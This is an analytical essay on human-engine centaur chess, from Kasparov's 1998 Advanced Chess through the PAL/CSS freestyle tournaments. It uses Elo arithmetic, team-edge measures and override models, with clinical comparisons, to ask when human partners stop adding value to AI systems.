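# Centaur chess and the disappearing advantage of human-computer teams

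## Human-engine chess teams and how their advantage is measured

Centaur chess is played by teams, called centaurs, of one or more humans and one or more engines (programs that evaluate positions and choose moves). A human makes the final choice of each move. Garry Kasparov, the Russian world champion, brought the idea to top-level play in 1998, a year after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat him in a match. For some years, good centaurs could beat both the best humans and the best engines playing alone. That advantage then shrank as engines improved further.

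People outside chess have often cited this history. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, spoke of "centaur warfighting", and others have pointed to the chess teams as a reason to think that people will stay useful however capable AI becomes. Whether chess supports that conclusion depends on who beat whom and what resources each side had.

### Three ways to play with an engine

Kasparov called his version Advanced Chess. In June 1998 he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each player had a PC running the chess software of his choice. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov tied the idea to Moravec's paradox, that computers tend to be good at what humans are bad at, and the reverse. The engine would catch tactical blunders so the player could spend his time on plans. A month before the match, Kasparov had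 beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With engines on both sides they drew 3–3, and Kasparov then won a blitz play-off without computers, as The Independent reported in 1999. He concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. That may be right, but six games are weak evidence. The match could not show whether a centaur plays better than an engine, because no engine played alone.

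Freestyle chess dropped the restrictions. (The name now also refers to Chess960, a different game with a shuffled starting position.) In *Freestyle Blitz Tournament on August 7, 2004*, Althofer and Klaustermeyer (2004) invited "anything that plays chess", whether a single human, a single computer or a team of any mix. Each side had seven minutes plus two seconds a move. A bigger event followed on Playchess, the server of the German software company ChessBase, with an open qualifier, a main tournament that titled players joined, and a knock-out for the last eight. Entrants could run engines, consult opening books or telephone a former world champion, according to ChessBase's *The $20,000 free-for-all chess tournament* (2005).

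"Centaur" was the Playchess term for a human and a machine working together. ChessBase's *eleven qualify for main freestyle tournament* records that some entrants ran computers with no human intervention. Freestyle events are unusually valuable as evidence because centaurs and unaided engines met in the same tournament under the same time control. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, also distinguishes freestyle from Advanced Chess by how the work is organised. In Advanced Chess a single player uses engines to extend his own analysis, while a freestyle team may have several engines and several people to coordinate.

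Correspondence chess is much slower, with opponents sending each other moves over months, now mostly through a web server. Under the International Correspondence Chess Federation's rules (ICCF, 2026), players must decide their own moves but may first consult engines, books, game databases and endgame tablebases (complete solutions of positions with few pieces). The standard clock gives each player 50 days for every ten moves. Other organisations run a separate class without engines. CCLA's *Rules of play*, for example, forbid engines in "Traditional" games but permit them in "Advanced" ones.

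Everyone who uses an engine in an ICCF event is formally a centaur. In practice, nobody can tell a player who copies the engine's first choice from one who has spent a week testing it against other moves. ICCF results therefore compare centaurs with one another and include no separate score for the engine alone.

### Elo

A chess game yields a number: one point for a win, half a point for a draw, nothing for a loss. The Elo scale turns such results into ratings, on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. If a player has d points more than the opponent, the expected share of the points is

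E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a difference of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 76 points. This could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish between them. A 400-point difference gives odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91 per cent. Lichess, a free chess server, explains that the 10 and the 400 are conventions, which Arpad Elo picked so that the numbers would roughly match a scale players already knew.

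The formula can also be used to estimate a rating difference from a score. A centaur that scores 55 points in 100 games against an engine is about 35 Elo points stronger, if the score fairly reflects their strength. But the score may partly reflect luck. Between two equal opponents who draw half their games, luck alone will typically move a 100-game score by three or four points either way. A score of 55 out of 100 is therefore only suggestive, and a tournament of nine or ten games is too short to detect an advantage of that size.

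The international chess federation's rating regulations (FIDE (2023)) describe the scale as arbitrary, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. Those differences apply only between players who have faced each other or share opponents. A centaur's rating from freestyle events and an engine's rating from engine tournaments therefore can't show how far apart the two are in strength unless some games connect the two groups.

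### Augmentation and team edge

"The team did better" can mean two things, and a good deal of loose talk about centaurs comes from mixing them up. Write P(H) for the performance of the human alone on some measure, P(A) for the AI alone and P(H+A) for the team. Ciancarini and Pareschi then define

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

team edge = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is how much better the human performs with the AI than alone. The team edge, which most of the literature calls synergy, is how much better the team performs than its stronger member alone. Only the team edge is relevant to whether the human still belongs in the team.

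Some invented scores show how much the two can differ. Suppose one human, a series of improving engines, and the team the human forms with each engine all play 100 games each against the same group of opponents.

| | Human alone | Engine alone | Team | Augmentation | Team edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak engine | 30 | 25 | 40 | +10 | +10 |
| Better engine | 30 | 45 | 52 | +22 | +7 |
| Strong engine | 30 | 70 | 66 | +36 | −4 |

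In the bottom row, the engine scores 70 alone but only 66 with the human. Comparing only the first and third columns would miss this, because the human gains more from each new engine than from the last. The team's deficit is about 32 Elo points, so it should expect to score roughly 45 per cent in a match against its own engine. A team can in principle avoid falling below its engine by copying every move, but the human has to be willing to do that.

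Augmentation and team edge are equal while the human is the stronger partner, as in the top row, but they differ once the engine overtakes the human. Omitting the AI-alone score from a study therefore does little harm early in a technology's development but is seriously misleading later, when the comparison matters most.

Measuring a team's advantage requires testing the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same task. This comparison is surprisingly rare, given how clear chess results are. Of the 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven evaluated human-AI synergy, and none of those concerned large language models. For some outcomes, the comparison is impossible. When a study measures how much a person learned from an engine, for example, there is no engine-alone score, so it can measure only augmentation.

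### Human period, centaur period, AI period

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg Periods*, generalised the chess story to other fields. Their proposal is that there will be no single moment at which AI overtakes people. Each field passes through up to three stages, on its own schedule:

- In the human period, humans clearly outperform AI, which at some point begins to help a little. The 2023 examples were alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and high-level decisions in organisations.
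- In what they call the cyborg period, and what is here the centaur period, humans and AI are of comparable power but have different strengths, so teams outperform both. They put programming, trading and visual art here.
- In the AI period, AI alone does about as well as a team, and the human contribution is "negligible to negative". They named chess, go and shogi.

The centaur period ends when the team edge falls to zero or below. Its beginning is harder to define, because even a little help from a weak AI produces a small positive edge. The line between the human period and the centaur period therefore depends on how much help one decides to count. Kulveit and Hadshar allowed that some fields might never enter an AI period, and that others might pass through the centaur period very quickly or skip it.

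### Equal time, equal hardware, equal money

A team's measured advantage depends on the test conditions as much as on the team, and the most obvious condition is thinking time. In León the players had an hour each per game, and Kasparov complained that this left little time to consult the machine. ICCF players average five days a move. Freestyle organisers kept adjusting the time limit. ChessBase reported that engines dominated the second tournament without their operators intervening, and the organisers raised the allowance for the third to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. They did this for the sake of the human players, according to ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*. A human needs minutes to compare two plans, whereas an engine can return a usable move in seconds. But extra time also lets the engine search deeper, so the team's advantage may change with the time limit,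 and one cannot say in advance whether a slower game favours the human or the engine.

Hardware was even more uneven, since freestyle teams could use whatever machines they liked (Nickel 2007, *Freestyle Chess*). The two amateurs who won the 2005 event ran three computers at once. A 32-processor machine came sixth in the final of the sixth tournament (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). If a team with three computers beats an engine running on one, the credit might belong to the people or to the two extra computers. The human contribution is probably bigger than the score suggests when a team on a laptop beats a far larger machine, unless the laptop had the better program.

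A comparison on equal hardware leaves out the cost of the human. Suppose an engine scores 70 on one machine and a human-engine team scores 73 on the same machine, an advantage of three points. If the human's fee would buy a second machine, and the engine alone would score 75 on the two together, then the team is better at equal hardware but worse at equal cost. A player who already owns the computer can use the equal-hardware comparison to decide whether to stay at the board, but a sponsor deciding how to spend money needs the equal-cost comparison.

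A reader's comment under *Cyborg Periods* proposes telling the three periods apart by how a sponsor should divide $1,000 for a project between human labour and AI. In the human period, all of it should go to humans. In the centaur period, the best division gives some to each, and would still do so if the price of either changed about tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving a dollar to human labour would make the result worse, either because the dollar buys less capacity or because the human's input adds noise.

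Unlike a comparison of scores, the test works in fields where nobody can stage a match, because budgets are recorded. The commenter suggested tracking the split over time in trading, coding and advertising, but acknowledged two unresolved problems. Artists and philosophers already use weak AI tools somewhere in their business, so applying the test requires an artificial line around the core of the work. People who tell an AI system what they want also remain valuable even when they add nothing to the execution, and the commenter was not sure which period that situation belongs to.

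Another comment in the same discussion applies this reasoning to correspondence chess. The commenter noted that engine ratings usually come from tournaments on equal hardware, which makes them hard to compare with the results of centaurs, who can buy whatever hardware they like. The commenter guessed that more hardware could make up for whatever the human still contributes to a top team, and that $1 million of computing would add more than the human does. On that view, chess was already in the AI period for most practical purposes, even if a skilled human could still add something when the hardware was fixed. No match supported this guess, and testing it would require a match between a centaur and an engine running on more hardware.

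### The question about research

Kulveit and Hadshar thought these transitions would matter most in a few fields, including scientific research, and above all in AI research and alignment research. We could at least imagine the same three scores for research: humans alone, AI alone, and both together. The AI-alone score would measure an autonomous AI researcher, a system that carries a project from question to result without human intervention. Such a system may eventually do as well as a team that includes people, given the same time, computing power and money. When might that happen, and how much can we learn about the timing from the history of chess?

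## What the teams achieved and what the humans did, 1998 to 2008

The León matches continued until 2002. After Kasparov's draw with Topalov, the Indian grandmaster Viswanathan Anand won three years running, then lost to Vladimir Kramnik in the final year. Both players had equally fast computers, so the matches between centaurs were fair. But, as in 1998, no engine entered on its own, so we can't tell from these matches whether Anand and Kramnik added anything to their engines' play.

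Eight PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments ran on Playchess from 2005 to 2008. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for them and entered Hydra, a chess computer it was developing with special-purpose hardware. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster from Berlin who played in most of the events, wrote most of the reports on them.

### The PAL/CSS tournaments

Each tournament began with a main stage, usually of eight rounds, in which entrants played opponents with similar scores. The top eight or ten then advanced to a knock-out in 2005 and to a round-robin final in later years. According to Nickel, one player let his engine choose every move for a round so he could watch the Netherlands play Ivory Coast. The table covers the first six tournaments, and "unattended" means that no human intervened during the entrant's games.

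| Tournament | Entrants in main stage | Minutes per game + seconds per move | Winner of main stage | Finalists that qualified unattended | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2005 | 43 | 60 + 15 | ZackS | 1 of 8 | ZackS |
| 2nd, spring 2006 | 146 | 45 + 5 | Vvarkey (unattended) | 3 or 4 of 8 | Zor_champ |
| 3rd, summer 2006 | over 100 | 60 + 15 | Rajlich and Intagrand, tied | none of 8 | Rajlich |
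| 4th, autumn 2006 | 76 | 60 + 15 | Nebula (unattended) | 2 of 10 | Xakru |
| 5th, March 2007 | 131 | 60 + 15 | 17 entrants tied | 2 of 10 | Flying Saucers |
| 6th, June 2007 | 112 | 60 + 15 | Mission Control (unattended) | 5 of 10 | Rajlich |

Anson Williams, a London engineer, won the seventh tournament in September 2007. Nickel had planned it as a single nine-round event with a slower time control of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. ChessBase reported that more than 90 players and teams entered the eighth in April 2008. The Italian correspondence player Eros Riccio won it after taking the last qualifying place.

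Centaurs won nearly all the titles at these events, but unattended engines won at least three of the main stages, so the common claim that a centaur always won is only partly true. In spring 2006, a copy of the engine Rybka running unattended on an ordinary Pentium PC won the main stage with 7.5 points out of 8, a point and a half more than anyone else. Its owner, Vigi Varkey, was a programmer unknown in the chess world, according to Nickel's *Freestyle tournament* (2006). Another unattended Rybka, Nebula, won the fourth main stage with 6.5 points, according to Nickel's *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. A third, Mission Control, ran on 32 processors and won the sixth with the same score.

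One title winner, Zor_champ, may not have been a human-computer team. Zor_champ was the name under which Hydra played, and in 2005 it had played with no human involvement. Before the second final, Nickel listed it alongside the engine players. ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18* later counted its operator as a centaur, but only as an assumption ("we must assume"). The operator did not disclose his methods. Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reported that an unassisted Rybka came third in the second final, behind Zor_champ and a team led by Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich.

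Counting who qualified for the final is more informative than counting winners. In the second tournament, 24 entrants let their engines play unattended throughout, nearly 100 played as centaurs, and 25 switched between the two. About one in eight of the unattended engines reached the final, against about one in twenty of the centaurs. The longer time limit of the third tournament reversed this, and none of the roughly 30 unattended engines reached the final. If they had been exactly as good as the other entrants, that would have happened about 6 per cent of the time. Three of them reached the tie-breaks, and Nickel thought a different outcome was equally possible.

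One finalist estimated that unattended engines made up 30 to 50 per cent of the field in the fourth tournament, but they took only two of the ten qualifying places. By the sixth, they made up about half of both the field and the qualifiers, according to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). Except perhaps in the third and fourth tournaments, these counts don't show that the average centaur was better than an engine left alone, but many weak centaurs lowered that average.

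The finals matched the best entrants against each other. In the fourth final, the two unattended engines, Nebula and Jazzled, scored 9 points from 16 games against the other eight finalists, which is slightly better than even and could easily be luck. Both finished a point behind the winning team, Xakru. Nickel called the result "a clear, but lucky dominance" of skilful centaurs. *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006) points out that Nebula would have caught Xakru by winning its last game.

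The sixth final is the best evidence that centaurs outperformed unattended engines. The four entrants who had qualified with unattended engines, and are not known to have changed method, finished sixth, seventh, eighth and tenth. If they stayed unattended, they scored 7.5 points from 21 games against centaurs, which corresponds to a team edge of roughly 100 Elo points. The shortfall is about twice what luck would typically produce at that draw rate. Hardware doesn't explain the shortfall, since Mission Control had far more than anyone else.

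Klosterfrau, the centaur team of the German international master Dennis Breder, came fourth, half a point behind the winner. But Nickel reported that it had human input in only two of its nine games. In the other seven, its engine scored 4.5 points, including one because an opponent ran out of time.

After that final, Nickel also published a rating list based on 2,445 freestyle games among centaurs and unattended engines. Varkey's engine was first at 2754, Rajlich's team was second at 2740, and Mission Control was fourth at 2716. However, Varkey's rating came from only 15 games and could easily be 75 points off in either direction. Judging by the same figures, his engine scored about 3 out of 7 in the final, after 7.5 out of 8 in the main stage.

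Nickel attributed such collapses to preparation. In a main stage, nobody knows who the next opponent will be. Before a final, a centaur has weeks to study an engine's games and look for openings the engine handles badly, and the engine will not detect this. Both unattended qualifiers in the fifth tournament switched to centaur play for the final, which Nickel attributed to fear of such preparation, although an opponent still described one of them as an engine-only player in the second round. The finals did show a team advantage, but part of it came from humans studying particular opponents. It is unclear how much of that advantage would have remained against an engine nobody had seen before.

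### ZackS and the claim about process

The most famous freestyle result was ZackS's win in the first tournament. ZackS was two friends from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), although Stephen gave his as 1381. These are ordinary club ratings. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below a grandmaster should expect to score about one point in 300 games against them.

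ZackS won the open qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main stage with 6.5 out of 8, finishing a point ahead of the field each time. In the final it won 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had another strong player helping him. Some spectators thought Kasparov must be behind ZackS, but he denied it.

In his 2010 essay, Kasparov generalized from the victory, arguing that the process by which people and machines worked together mattered most. With a good process, he argued, weak players with ordinary computers could outperform a strong computer on its own, and even strong players who had computers but used them less well.

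Of these two claims, ZackS's victories over grandmasters bear only on the one about strong players with computers. Dobrov had engines too, so the final compared one team with another. The result is decent evidence that knowing how to use an engine can make up for a large gap in chess skill. But ZackS would also have won if both teams had been weaker than their own engines and Dobrov's had interfered more. Showing that teams had an edge over engines requires results against engines that played alone.

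In 2005 those results favoured the teams. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the 16-processor Hydra, playing unattended, finished 24th with 3.5 out of 8. A 32-processor Hydra with human help scored only 4, but its developers had installed that version two days earlier and barely tested it. Dieb Fritz, the one unattended engine to reach the quarter-finals, lost there to a grandmaster with a slower machine. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet.

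That was a fair reading at the time, but it held for only nine months. According to ChessBase (2006), ZackS came 63rd in the next tournament, and only two of about thirty titled entrants were thought to have qualified for the final, though a grandmaster later turned out to be on Rajlich's team. Kasparov's essay relied on the 2005 tournament, even though it came out four years after Varkey's unattended engine had beaten nearly everyone.

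Nickel provided another direct test in correspondence games against Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines in the world. Working alone, with ordinary computers and other engines to help him analyse, he won two games and drew a third over several months. The result could have been luck, since if two equal opponents draw half their games, a given side will score at least 2.5 points out of 3 about one time in nine. Correspondence chess also gave Nickel days to check each idea, while a freestyle player had a minute or two.

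### Judging the moves instead of the results

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used a newer engine to examine the moves rather than counting points. Each game has dozens of moves, so even a short tournament yields a good deal of data.

His main comparison set 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments against 849 by engines in the same years. A performance was one entrant's games in one event, and had to include at least 100 moves. Half of the engine performances came from international computer tournaments. The rest came from CEGT, a group that tests engines in long matches, which Regan cut into ten-game segments. Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, searched every position to a depth of 19 (a setting of its search, counted in single moves by either side). Regan then used three measures:

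- Move matching is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error is the average amount, in pawns, by which Stockfish thinks the move played was worse than its own.
- Scaled error is the same average, adjusted for how lopsided the position already was. Humans make bigger errors once one side is ahead by even half a pawn, and engines do so only slightly less.

He threw out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

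Move matching and error can give different results. Suppose Stockfish rates one move at 0.40 and another at 0.38. A player who chooses the second fails to match but loses only 0.02 of a pawn. A two-pawn blunder also counts as one failure to match, but adds a hundred times as much error. A team that nearly always found the best move but occasionally blundered could therefore do very well on matching and only moderately well on error.

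Regan found that freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places on move matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If the groups were equal, they would have taken about half. On the two error measures, they fell slightly short of their proportional share. Regan attributed this to CEGT, whose engines dominated all the other computer events on error. When he added engines from the five years after 2008, freestyle entrants still led on move matching and came close to their proportional share on error.

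Regan worried most about which engine to use to evaluate the moves. His 2010 version of the study had used Rybka 3, and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves might have matched its choices for that reason alone. This is much less of a problem with Stockfish, because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed in those years. He also noted that comparing 2008 teams with 2013 engines is unfair to the teams. His analysis rarely took more than 20 seconds a move, less than the players had used. He argued that it could still measure overall quality, much as a coarse net can compare how many particles two bodies of water contain.

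Two other differences matter when judging the teams' edge. The CEGT games that Regan used gave each side two hours for the first 40 moves, while most freestyle games gave an hour plus 15 seconds a move, so the engines with the lowest error also had more time. The 850 freestyle performances came from the whole PAL/CSS series, including the unattended engines, which made up about half of the field by the sixth tournament. Regan's "freestyle" group therefore mixes centaurs and engines, and some of its top places may belong to unattended engines. I think the move-matching result is real evidence that freestyle entries included some exceptionally good play, but much weaker evidence about how much of it was due to people.

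### What the human did

Players' own accounts are a better guide to where a human contribution could have come from. The biggest job was preparing openings before the game. Engines of the time played the first moves from a stored book, and in a sharp opening one new move could decide the game before the engine's search could help. Stephen had played over 10,000 engine games on Playchess, hundreds of them in the line that ZackS used to win its third game against Dobrov. In Stephen and Cramton's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), he describes choosing a move order that Dobrov was likely to answer from habit. By the sixteenth move ZackS had more time on its clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used several minutes.

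The same method worked against machines. In the first round of the sixth final, the team Flyingfatman steered Mission Control, a 32-processor engine, into a heavily analysed line of the Sicilian Defence and then played a fairly new move. The engine left its opening book, kept playing quickly, and resigned five moves later.

Unattended engines also relied on human preparation, because people had made their opening books. Nebula's book often covered about 25 moves, and Mission Control's operator credited better book preparation for his improvement. Unattended engines' results therefore show how well a machine plays without human help during the game, but not how well it would play without human preparation. However, Cato the Younger, the team that came second in the fifth tournament, had spent years on its book and said that the book had not decided a single game of the event. The book's purpose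 was to avoid traps and reach a playable position.

During a game, the human players had to choose between engines that disagreed. ZackS usually narrowed each decision to three candidate moves or fewer. Its two players analysed different moves separately, then compared the promising lines in two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had learned what kinds of position each engine misjudged, and sometimes they overrode all the engines. At move 23 of the game against Dobrov, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but the players moved their queen because they thought this would force Dobrov to misplace his. They won, but that doesn't prove they were right to override the engines.

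Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician who won the fifth tournament as Flying Saucers, used only one engine, Rybka. He told Nickel that knowing one engine's weak points well was worth more than consulting a second or third. The team Xakru used up to four computers and three engines. One of its two players regularly opposed the engines and steered for confusing positions.

Directing the search was a different skill from choosing among its results. An engine examines a vast number of continuations, but only to a limited depth, which players called the horizon. A decisive move just beyond the horizon does not affect the engine's evaluation. A human who suspects there is such a move can enter the first few moves by hand and let the engine search from there, which pushes the horizon further out. He then steps back a move, checks the alternatives and repeats. Flyingfatman used this method to find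 the winning idea against Mission Control, which depended on giving up a rook for a knight six moves later. Mission Control searched about 21 single moves ahead on average, but detected the idea only when it was too late to defend.

Nielsen divided the work between two machines and decided how to use their computing power. The faster one searched the single best line as deeply as possible. The slower one showed the best two, three or four moves, so he could see whether a move was forced or there were alternatives worth exploring.

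In an endgame from the fourth tournament, Zor_champ had a winning pawn breakthrough against an unattended Rybka. Spectators could see it, but no engine found it. With two minutes left, Zor_champ shuffled its pieces until about the hundredth move before playing the breakthrough, Nickel reported. Neither its hardware nor any human helping it had found the plan sooner, and a strong player looking at the board would probably have won more quickly.

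All of these jobs used up time on the team's clock. Engines need little help to divide an hour sensibly among sixty moves, but a team that investigates every position will run out of time. Teams had to recognise the few moves that deserved a long think. In the third final, Rajlich's team spent 31 minutes on a single move, held its position and went on to win the tournament. Rentner2, the team of the international master Jörg Blauert, repeatedly fell into time trouble in the fourth final and scored 3.5 out of 9. Nickel guessed that Rentner2 had more human input than any other finalist.

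Adding people could make this worse. Equidistance brought four players and six computers to the second tournament and constantly risked running short of time. Nickel and a friend lost a tie-break in the third after failing to divide the work. They planned to enter separately next time, sitting side by side at their own PCs.

Humans also made mistakes that engines do not. A correspondence player in the third final twice dropped a piece on the wrong square with his mouse, and the first slip turned an equal position into a lost one. According to *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006), good positional ideas from the human players decided games, but human failure explained many of the errors. Such errors reduced the teams' advantage, and at a fast time limit they might eliminate it.

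### Whether chess skill mattered

ZackS's win suggests that ordinary chess skill mattered little, and later results partly support this. None of the grandmasters who entered the sixth tournament under their own names reached its final, and two of the three members of Cato the Younger had no rating. But the two-time champion Rajlich was an international master, and his team included another international master and, in 2006, a grandmaster. Strong players clearly needed more than chess skill to win, though their skill does not seem to have been a handicap.

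ZackS's record is roughly what one would expect from a good team that had one excellent month. Stephen and Cramton never won again, but they kept reaching finals, together or under other names. After 65 rated games, ZackS had scored 58 per cent and ranked 33rd on Nickel's list, well above several grandmasters.

In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Strategic Management Journal, 2023), Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared results from conventional, centaur and engine tournaments to see whether skill at ordinary chess still helped players win once everyone had an engine. They found that it was unrelated, or even negatively related, to success as a centaur. Some players still did consistently better than others, and the difference came from how well they worked with engines.

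Their explanation has two parts. The engine takes over the calculation that strong players excel at, so calculating well no longer gives a player an advantage. It also creates a new skill, getting more out of the engine than others do. ZackS fits this explanation very well, as do the hours Nielsen spent learning where Rybka went wrong.

I'm less convinced by the negative relationship, because people chose whether to enter centaur tournaments. A grandmaster might enter out of curiosity, with a laptop and no practice, but a club player had little reason to enter unless he was already good with engines. Among the entrants, weaker players would then tend to be better with engines than stronger ones, even if chess skill helped everyone. Nielsen thought he lost games because his lack of chess knowledge limited the kinds of position he could safely enter. He also thought an average player could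 succeed as long as the team had no clear weakness in hardware, openings, practice with engines or understanding of chess.

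## Why a weaker partner's help runs out

It seems that a centaur can never be weaker than its own engine, because a sensible human can always do at least as well by copying the engine's moves. A reader of *Cyborg Periods* used this argument to question whether chess belonged in the AI period.

A team that always copies the engine has no edge over it, positive or negative. To outscore the engine, the team must sometimes play a different move from the one the engine would have played alone, and each of those changes can be a mistake. This applies even to a player who steers the engine's search, because steering makes no difference unless it changes the move.

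Tomáš Gavenčiak, who proposed the $1,000 test in a comment under the same post, addressed the more general argument that adding a human's thinking to a system shouldn't make it worse. He wrote that this is true in principle, but only in a very idealised case. If the human's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9 per cent of cases, the other 0.1 per cent is useful only if someone can identify those cases, which may be hard to do reliably.

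### When an override pays

Some invented numbers show how much depends on telling the cases apart. Let the engine choose a bad move in a share r of positions. When it does, the human notices and plays something better with probability s. When the engine's move is good, the human wrongly objects and plays something worse with probability f. Right overrides then occur in a share rs of all positions and wrong ones in a share (1 − r)f, so the probability that a given override is right is

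q = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

A human with s = 0.6 and f = 0.02 catches most of the engine's errors and wrongly rejects one good move in fifty, or about one per game. The table shows how such a person would do over 1,000 positions with five different engines.

| Engine's error rate (r) | Engine errors | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Share of overrides that are right (q) | Net change in good moves |
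|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 16 | 88% | +104 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 61% | +11 |
| 3.2% | 32 | 19 | 19 | 50% | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 23% | −14 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | 20 | 3% | −19 |

The human is equally perceptive in every row, but right overrides become rare because a better engine makes fewer errors to catch. Wrong overrides stay near 20 because every engine makes plenty of good moves that the human can mistakenly reject.

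If a right override gains as much as a wrong one loses, overriding pays whenever q is above one half. In terms of the engine's error rate, that means

r > f / (s + f)

which is about 3.2 per cent for this human. Below that rate, the human should copy the engine. To break even against the engine in the bottom row while still catching 60 per cent of its errors, the human would have to cut wrong objections from one good move in 50 to about one in 1,700.

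Gains and losses are seldom equal, though. If a right override gains G and a wrong one loses L, the condition becomes

r > fL / (sG + fL)

When a wrong override loses three times as much as a right one gains, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. When a right override gains ten times as much as a wrong one loses, it falls to about 0.3 per cent. The second case is plausible in chess. Many positions offer several moves of almost the same value, so a needless departure from the engine's choice may lose only a few hundredths of a pawn, while a winning idea that the engine misses, like the one Flyingfatman found against Mission Control, can decide the game. Unequal stakes can therefore keep a human useful after wrong overrides outnumber right ones. But if the engine errs in 0.1 per cent of positions, this human's right overrides would have to gain 33 times as much as the wrong ones lose, before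 counting the time spent checking.

### Overrides in the clinic

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the equal-stakes rule for yes-or-no judgements. When the AI is more accurate than the human and the team accepts any answer on which the two agree, the team has an edge if and only if more than half of its overrides are right. The proof does not depend on how either partner reaches an answer.

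They checked the rule against seven sets of results from clinicians, who gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of the seven. In the four where it was more accurate than the clinicians, between 39 and 49 per cent of overrides were right, and the team did worse than the AI alone every time. In the other three, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate, between 59 and 83 per cent of overrides were right and the team had a slight advantage.

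The counts also give real values for s and f. In one of the four unsuccessful cases, doctors from across Europe judged short colonoscopy videos for possible bleeding. They kept a correct answer in 48 per cent of the cases that the AI got wrong, but rejected 15 per cent of its correct answers. At those rates, overriding the AI helps only if it is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time, and it was wrong 17 per cent of the time. In another study, endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions corrected only a third of the AI's errors but rejected just 3 per cent of its correct answers, so their threshold was only about 9 per cent, far below the AI's error rate of 27 per cent. Their overrides helped, even though they corrected a smaller share of errors, because they rarely rejected correct answers.

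In the other four cases, the failure seems to have come from clinicians trusting themselves too much. By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians kept a wrong answer against a correct AI roughly six to eleven times as often as they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The researchers instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The AI systems were also wrong 17 to 30 per cent of the time, so there were far more errors to correct than a strong chess engine would make.

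Campagner and colleagues also borrow the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" cases, meaning exceptions that a human can spot but a formula misses. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can safely overrule it. Such overrides are easy to get right because the human has a fact that the formula lacks. These cases are rare in chess because the human and the engine both have the full position. The main extra information a human may have is who the opponent is and how that opponent tends to play. This may partly explain why preparation for particular opponents mattered so much in the freestyle finals.

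### Objecting less often

A human who demands more evidence before objecting will make fewer wrong overrides but also let more real errors through, so f and s fall together. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this choice with signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general readiness to accept advice. When the AI is more accurate than the human, accepting its advice more readily improves the result. This can work even for people who are poor at telling good advice from bad, because they gain more from following the better partner than they lose from its occasional errors.

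The same approach shows how much a perfectly disciplined human could contribute in the invented example. Suppose the human's suspicion of the engine's moves follows a bell curve for good moves and an identical curve, shifted upwards, for bad ones. The values s = 0.6 and f = 0.02 fix the distance between the two curves at about 2.3 standard deviations. The human can choose only how suspicious to be before objecting.

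When the engine errs in 5 per cent of positions, the best policy is a little stricter than the original one. The human catches 45 per cent of the errors, wrongly objects to fewer than one good move in a hundred, and gains 15 good moves per 1,000 positions instead of 11. When the engine errs in 0.1 per cent of positions, the human does best to object about once in 20,000 positions, or less than once in 300 games. About two in three of those objections would be right, for a net gain of one good move in roughly 62,000 positions.

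These last figures depend heavily on the far ends of the curves and shouldn't be taken literally. But they show that the human's contribution can become too small for any tournament to detect without turning negative or even reaching zero.

A real player would also struggle to find the best policy. An engine that errs in 0.1 per cent of positions makes about one error every seventeen games, and nothing shows the player where it happened. Someone who learned when to object while using a weaker engine would get little feedback that the habit no longer helped.

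The example also holds s constant, but s could rise or fall as the engine improves. If the engine stops making short-range tactical errors first, its remaining errors may be mistakes of long-range planning, which humans are relatively good at noticing. If its judgement of plans also improves, the remaining errors may be ones that humans make too, and a partner who makes the same mistake can't correct it.

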